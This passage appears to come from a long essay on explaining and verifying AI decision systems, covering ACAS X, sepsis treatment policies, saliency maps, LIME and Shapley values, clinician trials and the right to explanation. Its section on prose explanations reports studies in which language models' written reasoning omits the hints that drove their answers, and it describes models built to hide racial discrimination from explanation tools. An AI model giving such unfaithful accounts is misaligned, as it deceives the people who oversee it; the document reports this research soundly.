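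The researchers used the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions for sepsis to build a Markov decision process like the one behind ACAS X. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and estimated the transition probabilities by counting what had happened to past patients. Every four hours, the policy chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died.

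In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the policy recommended. The doses may have been good, but doctors also often give unusually large doses to patients who are already dying. A policy that recommends moderate doses would therefore seem to do well because it matches how doctors treat less sick patients.

Statisticians can partly correct for this by weighting each patient according to

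$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy would give treatment $a_t$ to a patient in state $s_t$, and $b$ is the probability that doctors would. A patient counts for more if her treatment was typical of the policy but unusual for doctors.

The weights multiply over time, so most patients soon count for almost nothing. If a doctor's dose has an independent 80 per cent chance of matching the policy's at each of the 18 decisions in three days, about 2 per cent of patients receive matching doses throughout. At 50 per cent, about four in a million do. An estimate from thousands of admissions can therefore depend on a handful of patients. The weights also correct only for what the records contain, and a doctor may have chosen a dose because of something she saw at the bedside and never wrote down.

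Researchers have since found ways to make the task easier. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor and colleagues, 2022) defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision and checked how often the AI Clinician recommended them. It recommended three of the four less often than doctors chose them. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) studied the single decision of when to start one drug. Many more patients receive treatment that matches a rule of that kind, and those who did were less likely to die. But doctors decided who got the drug, so it would still take a randomised trial to show that following the rule saves lives.

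### Proving that advice is safe

Nobody can test every possible encounter between two aircraft, but engineers can sometimes prove a claim about all of them at once. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or a precise description of it, has a stated property in every case the assumptions cover. If the proof fails, the attempt may produce a counterexample, a case in which the property doesn't hold.

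In *Formal Verification of ACAS X*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used the equations of motion to work out the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice would keep the aircraft apart, provided that the pilot followed it and the other aircraft kept to a straight course. They checked the proof with a computer, then compared these safe regions with advice from a version of the real table. In some situations the table's advice fell outside the safe region. A collision wasn't always likely in these situations, because the system could still strengthen or reverse its advice later, but the comparison gave the designers specific cases to examine.

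Networks are harder to verify than tables. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system to suit it. Nobody designs a network's weights. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) nevertheless verified some properties of a prototype that divided the ACAS Xu table among 45 small networks. Each network had 300 units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, but there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Their program saved work by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

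It proved, for example, that certain networks would always advise a turn when an intruder was directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It also found an input for which one network violated another required property. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed either to repeat that advice or to indicate that no turn was needed, but for this input it did neither.

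These properties concern one piece of advice at a time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that never turned, and still found encounters in which the aircraft collided. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, an earlier network had been safer than the table on average. The two results are compatible because a low average rate of near collisions can still include rare encounters in which the advice fails. A search designed to find those encounters doesn't depend on them coming up by chance.

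Proofs also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ. For example, many neural network verifiers don't fully account for rounding in computer arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, by Jia and Rinard, used this to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved.

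A proof doesn't have to explain the advice either. Suppose engineers prove that a left turn will keep two aircraft apart as long as the intruder flies straight. The pilot then has a very good reason to turn left, and knows to be more careful if the intruder starts to turn. But a right turn might have been just as safe, so she still doesn't know why the system recommended left.

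## Do the explanations that can be produced improve decisions?

Engineers have two ways to explain to a pilot why the system chose left over right. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Or they can keep the opaque model and use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output made afterwards. People may decide no better with an explanation than without one, and researchers have tested this many times, often on doctors.

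### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for interpretable models. One of her examples is a scoring system that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds one point for two or more earlier arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Two more items concern the person's arrest record. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9 per cent.

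A computer chose those items and points from records. Methods of this kind search for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{errors of } f \text{ on } n \text{ training cases}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of making the model longer. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the computer adds another rule only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases. Using records from Broward County in Florida, one such program produced three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. They predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 factors. COMPAS is a weak opponent, because experts designed it by hand and it is secret rather than complicated. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at this task.

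She gives several practical reasons for preferring the short model. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas anyone who read the short model's three rules would see that they ignore it too. Long questionnaires also make typing mistakes more likely. If each of 130 answers independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73 per cent.

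Her view that readable models are easier to improve comes partly from her work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

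Rudin's evidence that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as ages and arrests. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues accept her point for data like these but expect a real loss of accuracy for medical images and genetic sequences. Rudin thinks that even image models can be partly interpretable without becoming less accurate.

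Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also considers interpretable models the most promising answer to opacity in medicine. Opacity matters to Grote because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, and harder for clinicians to make good decisions with models. Some evidence suggests that interpretable models may not help much with the second problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in a comparison got the same predictions, but only some could see how the model calculated them. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions, but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

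The people guessing prices were members of the public, so doctors might do better. But a doctor with one patient in front of her is in a position more like theirs than like that of Rudin's electricity team, which had months to study its models.

### Three methods of post-hoc explanation

To make the simplest kind of saliency map, the computer calculates

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

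for every pixel $x_i$, where $f$ is the network's score for, say, pneumonia. This is how quickly the score would change if that pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The computer then colours the pixels with the largest values. The map identifies where the network is sensitive but not what it makes of what is there. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

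*Local surrogate models* imitate an opaque model near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known method, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). For one patient, the computer makes many copies of the record with some details changed and runs the opaque model $f$ on each copy $z$. It then finds a simple model $g$, usually a short weighted sum, that makes

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

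small, where $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient. The doctor sees $g$. As Babic and colleagues stress, the computer fits this second model to the opaque model's predictions and not to what happened to patients. A good surrogate will therefore reproduce the opaque model's mistakes.

*Shapley values* divide a prediction among the features that went into it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group of players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) made them popular for learned models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Suppose a model gives an average patient a risk of 10 per cent. Feature A alone raises this to 20 per cent, feature B alone raises it to 14, and a patient with both has a risk of 40. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

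| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| B, then A | 40 − 14 = 26 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

The two credits add up to 30 points, which is the whole difference between this patient and the average one. In general, feature $i$ out of $n$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Twenty features can come in more than $10^{18}$ orders, so programs usually estimate the average or take advantage of the model's structure.

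A doctor could easily misread the 18 points. If she removed A from this patient's record, the model's output would fall by 26 points, from 40 to 14. The drop is larger than 18 because 16 of the 30 points appear only when A and B occur together, and the method assigns half of them to each.

She also can't learn from the credits what causes the disease. Suppose the model predicts sepsis and A is a prescription for antibiotics, which Epic's first sepsis model used as a predictor. The 18 points correctly describe the model's output, but withholding the antibiotics would not make the patient safer, because the doctor prescribed them when she suspected an infection. If A were instead something that causes sepsis, the calculation would be the same, because it uses only the model's outputs.

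Most models need a value for every feature, so even to test "A alone" the program has to fill in a value for B, often by borrowing values from other patients. This can create combinations of A and B that no patient could have, and different ways of filling in B can give different credits.

### Can an explanation reassure people without informing them?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map ought to change. Some methods' maps did change, including those from the simple method described above. But maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of a program that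 just traces edges. Such a map can follow the outline of a dog and look convincing even if the network can no longer recognise dogs.

Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how a model works. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to justify. A complicated device may contain several opaque parts, so somebody investigating a mistake would have to combine several approximate explanations. For most medical devices, Babic and colleagues would rather regulators ask for good clinical trials. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, as an engineer can do with the ACAS X table.

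*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), makes a similar criticism, using a chest X-ray as an example. A network diagnoses pneumonia, and a map highlights part of the lung. The network may have responded to a cloudy patch there, which would be a good reason for the diagnosis, or to the edge of the heart, or to some texture left by the scanner. The doctor has to guess which, and will probably assume that the network responded to whatever she would have noticed herself.

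An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model reached them. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race. Conversely, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real people's records but not on the artificial records the explanation programs generate. The explanations then largely hid the discrimination.

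Explanations have nevertheless helped researchers find serious faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. People who examined how it worked found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. In the COVID-19 research described earlier, saliency maps highlighted text markers on the X-rays. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first 10 of them trusted it, but only 3 did after seeing which parts of the pictures it had used.

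These successes contradict the criticisms less than they might seem to. A researcher who reads hundreds of explanations needs only some to be informative, and she can test any suspicion with an experiment. Babic and colleagues accept this use. A doctor, by contrast, usually gets one explanation for one patient and has to decide what to do.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic fault. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model, they were right 73 per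 cent of the time.

Six of the cases came with a model's predictions, some accurate and some biased. For example, one biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia simply because a patient was 80 or older. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also receive explanations in the form of maps laid over the X-rays, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
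|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study can't rule out that the explanations prevented more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the bias, but they very probably didn't prevent all of it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but a clinician had to notice this and realise what it meant.

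This was an online survey about written cases, so the clinicians couldn't examine anyone or order another test. They also had no time to get used to the model. In a hospital, a doctor who kept seeing the model diagnose pneumonia in her oldest patients might eventually become suspicious of it, whether or not she was shown the maps.

### People and models together

Jabbour's result is fairly typical of a larger literature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people alone, the system alone, and the two together performed. On average, people with a system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

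People and the system together did better than either alone when the people were the more accurate of the two, but not when the system was. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time and the system 73 per cent, and together they scored 69. When identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent and the system 73, and together they scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

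Explanations from the system made no significant difference on average. Experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in many other ways, which weakens this evidence. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average could hide explanations that helped in some and hurt in others. The participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on dividing the work, so that the system does only the parts it does better than people. Only three of the experiments they reviewed had tried this.

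More recent studies directly compare people with and without explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without help, 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Because each surgeon saw the three versions in the same order, some of the gains might have come from looking at the scans again.

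Other experiments have found small benefits. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Explanations in ordinary language raised it by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. The explanations didn't measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that members of the public were more likely to judge radiology reports correctly when they had explanations. This may be partly because laypeople have more to learn from an explanation than neurosurgeons do.

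### Systems that explain themselves in prose

A language model can give a diagnosis and then write several paragraphs of reasons for it. A faithful explanation would report what produced the diagnosis, but a model can write plausible medical reasons even if they played no part. The shoppers did something similar when they praised the stockings' knit without mentioning their position, although a model's reasons can be tested by changing its input many times.

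In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, which made the models more likely to choose A on the next question. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but these can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average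 than those that mentioned it.

In a later study by the research organisation METR, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), when hints were too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing, its written reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used them. So written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer. But a doctor can't easily tell whether the model needed it to reach a familiar diagnosis. The models in all three studies are also now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

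Unfaithful reasons could still be useful if they helped a doctor judge the answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

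Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists catch the model's mistakes. However, asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. That extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers compared only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every form, the reasoning had no significant effect. But the reasoning still had an advantage in a different analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy, and the restricted comparison leaves out many of the cases where help matters most, so a modest benefit remains possible.

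When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who saw the plain output. Those given a list of five possible diagnoses followed the wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time. The reasoning therefore appears to help radiologists catch errors only when it is compared with the list. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it slightly more often if the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0 per cent) than if it didn't (90.8 per cent), so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered little. These figures come from few cases, since the step-by-step version gave only four wrong diagnoses.

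Citations should be easier to check, because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

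The danger appears in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. When no citation seemed to support the model's answer, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Physicians already inclined to change their minds may have judged the sources more generously. No group saw the model's answers without citations, so the overall gain may have come from the answers alone.

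Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. Those given advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those given advice without them.

Doctors also follow bad advice that comes with no reasons, so fluent writing cannot fully explain why they follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7 to 19.8. Fluent writing plausibly makes this worse, according to the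 review, but it found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnoses with and without confident reasons and compare how often they accepted them.

Some doctors might do best by leaving the decision to the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning with access to a language model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a newer trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians improved with a model's help, whether it gave its opinion first or second, but didn't clearly beat the model alone. These trials used written cases, in which someone had already chosen and recorded the relevant facts. On a ward, the doctor has to find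 those facts and may know something the model doesn't.

### Detecting an error

An explanation is most valuable to a doctor when the model is wrong and she can still do something about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, says that clinicians need enough information about a system's purpose, limits, uncertainty and evidence to decide whether to trust, verify or reject it. An explanation can help a doctor make that decision only if it looks recognisably different to her when the model is wrong.

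Many explanations fail this test. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the features that contribute most to a model's correct predictions may also contribute most to its mistakes. A nurse can't use "high heart rate" to tell real sepsis alerts from false ones if it tops the list of contributing features for both. Citations are more helpful, but still not reliable enough to depend on. In the dermatology study, three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. The model was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where at least two physicians found a supporting citation, and on 65.8 per cent of the others. Of its 24 wrong answers, 11 appeared to have support.

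Explanations help most when checking one is much easier than solving the problem. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often if the system also drew its route, because they could check whether it went through a wall. Explanations in medicine can rarely be checked this way. A doctor can look at a scan to confirm that it shows a fracture, but not to confirm that the network relied on the fracture.

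Whether people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps in this way. Spitzer's radiologists found all three forms of output about equally helpful, although they followed wrong diagnoses far more often with one of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust. In it, people see a prediction first and the explanation afterwards, so that the researchers can measure what the explanation adds. A hospital could do the same with its sepsis model, using old cases that include plenty of false alarms and missed infections. If nurses reject more of the false alarms after seeing the explanations, and still act on the real ones, the explanations are improving their decisions.

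## What reasons are owed to the people a decision affects?

A nurse wants a sepsis alert explained so she can decide whether to act on it. People affected by a decision usually want an explanation for other purposes, such as correcting a mistake or doing better next time. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a self-employed decorator. The loan officer needs to know that the model often misjudges people with irregular incomes, because he should then review her application himself. The decorator needs to know that the bank's records still include a debt she paid off last year. She may have a claim to reasons even if the refusal was correct, since she might want to apply again.

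### Consent

In medicine, a patient's claim to reasons usually rests on informed consent. Her agreement to an operation counts only if she understands what it involves, what could go wrong and what else she could choose. She doesn't have to know why it works, just as people who take lithium don't have to know why lithium works. By the same standard, she can consent to treatment that a model recommended if she knows how likely it is to help, how well the model has done for patients like her, and any trade-off built into the recommendation, such as more pain for a longer life.

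Consent is less helpful to someone who has been refused. A hospital doesn't need a patient's permission not to operate, and a bank doesn't need the decorator's permission to turn her down. She did agree to let the bank use her data, but probably by ticking a box, before anyone knew what a model would infer from it. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that such consent rests on continuing trust and isn't settled once the box is ticked, so a company that later uses the data in ways the customer couldn't foresee owes her an explanation afterwards. This argument fits a bank and its customer fairly well, but it fits a credit agency less well, because the agency collects data from other companies and the decorator never chose to trust it.

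### Vredenburgh on informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what people can do with an explanation. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. used to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

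Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to influence the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. She thinks this interest is especially important when some people have authority over others who can't reasonably avoid the institution, such as a court, a welfare office, or a lender in a society where people need credit. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she holds that an interest like this supports a right only if the right protects it better than the alternatives would and imposes burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

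The explanation people need depends on what they want to do. To plan, a loan applicant needs to know what generally leads people to repay their loans, and which of those things count in her favour under the bank's rules. To contest a decision, she needs to know the rule behind it and the main reasons for that rule. Some employers, for example, reject job applicants with poor credit scores because they take the score as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who knows only that her score counted against her may not realise that the rejection rests on this doubtful assumption.

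Neither kind of explanation has to describe everything that happened in the individual case. The Australian government used a program to detect people who had claimed too much in welfare. The program spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their supposed debts were wrong without learning anything more about how the program had handled their own records.

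That is a favourable example because the rule was simple division. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests explaining decisions with a simpler model that approximates it, and she regards such explanations as possible and easy to produce. This seems the weakest step in her argument, because post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful to the model they describe. An applicant who relies on an inaccurate explanation could spend a year paying off a debt that did not affect the decision.

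Vredenburgh would forbid a procedure so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with it, if the stakes are high and the decision harms them or withholds something they are entitled to. For decisions that hand out benefits, she would accept rougher explanations as long as they left all applicants equally well placed. She would also give people free expert help to interpret the reasons and appeal. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate", and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign.

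### Reasons owed to the public, and a duty to consider

People who never apply for a loan still have an interest in how banks and governments use their power. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a summary from the research group MINT, describes the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. Publishing a system's rules and test results might meet much of this demand without an explanation to each person. A party to a court case needs more, because it is difficult to contest a decision without being able to find out how the judge's software affected it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base explanation rights on the value of being able to contest a decision.

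Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in forming beliefs about them and in acting on those beliefs. A parole board that followed an unexplained score might fail to consider a prisoner properly even if she never asked for reasons. On this account, the board itself needs reasons in order to give her the consideration it owes her. But a prisoner could reasonably prefer an accurate score to the careful attention of a board that makes more mistakes, so this duty has to be weighed against accuracy.

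### Karlan and Kugelberg's case against a right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular decision, a right to an explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on the idea that public rules need justifications citizens could accept. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want.

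The decorator's case shows how this could be true. If a bank employee reconsiders any refused application on request, he can remove the old debt without explaining the model to her, so she doesn't need the explanation. If the model is opaque enough, the bank has no accurate explanation to give. A regulator who compares thousands of decisions will also detect racial discrimination more reliably than applicants who each see only one.

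Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on science, such as restricting building on a street because of a flood model that hardly any resident could follow.

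Vredenburgh gives an example of what can go wrong when people have only evidence. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, took a personality test for each, and got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles it. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known what the score might mean. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that such people need audits and free legal help. That seems right when a test excludes many people in the same way.

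Their argument is less convincing about errors in a single file. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 5 per cent of consumers had errors in a credit report that could have made them pay more for a loan. An audit of the model wouldn't find these errors, but the decorator could find one in her own report if she knew that the bank had relied on it and that her debts had counted against her. She wouldn't need to know anything about the model's internal calculations.

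Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should be able to help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, contestation and planning better than exposing its workings. A bank might show the decorator that the repayments would take more than half her income. That would be a good reason to refuse, even if the model had reached its answer some other way. But if the bank lends to other people with the same income and repayments, this justification would conceal whatever else made the difference in her case, and she might have a strong complaint about that.

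### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

A human loan officer may also give a reason that had nothing to do with his decision. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) supports some right to explanation, but argues that critics often expect more from machines than they get from people. It quotes a researcher who says that well-dressed applicants have a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker. A judge may also decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent, and appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

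People explain themselves well enough for everyday purposes. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a description of her brain cells wouldn't help her friends understand why. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues adopt this idea and want explanations of machines at a similar level. For example, a motorist might learn that driving at night raised her insurance premium, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They object to a House of Lords committee's 2018 view that it was unacceptable to use a system with substantial effects on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Applied strictly, that standard could rule out an accurate system and leave the decision to a person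 who can't fully explain their decisions either.

Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for machines that become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, for which they think a stricter standard would probably be justified. But this seems a better reason to demand greater accuracy from machines than to demand more explanation. Zerilli and colleagues also know of nobody who has argued that machines could be more transparent than people.

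In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that we should normally demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Both sides of the debate agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical, and engineers can examine an algorithm's design much more easily than anyone can examine a brain. Engineers can also change the design, which makes people more responsible for what the algorithm does.

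Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Software pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Knowing this helps prevent another crash, whereas saying in everyday terms that the software "believed" the nose was too high does not. The example shows that investigators need details of the design, though it doesn't show that a passenger or a loan applicant needs them too.

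Their other argument concerns networks to which we can't attribute ordinary reasons. Suppose a network that recognises dogs relies heavily on the quantity

$$x_1^{7}\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^{3}}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each $x$ is the colour value of one pixel. No everyday belief about dogs corresponds to this number. We might find that changing one pixel would change the answer for one picture, but this might not help us predict the answer for the next. Günther and Kasirzadeh think we then have to fall back on the design. But knowing how many layers the network has wouldn't help a refused applicant much. If a bank's model were this opaque, a better response might be to use another model.

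In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill doesn't think there is a double standard. Hill accepts that people are opaque, but argues that their hidden processes are fairly stable, similar from one person to another, and won't lead to certain disastrous choices. AI systems, by contrast, learn from different data, with different goals, and change quickly. They might discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before or would think to check for. Hill would apply the same stricter standard to a new kind of human who was equally unpredictable. This is a strong reason to test machines more thoroughly, but it isn't obvious that giving each applicant an explanation would uncover an unfamiliar kind of discrimination.

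### A refused loan and a refused operation

Suppose a loan officer tells the decorator that her income is too irregular. The bank can't find out whether he would have decided differently if she had worn a better suit. With a model, the bank can remove the old debt from her record, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. This takes seconds, so Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument for asking more of machines applies well here. Yet the result is the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend, a statement of what would have changed the decision, and it doesn't require anyone to inspect the network.

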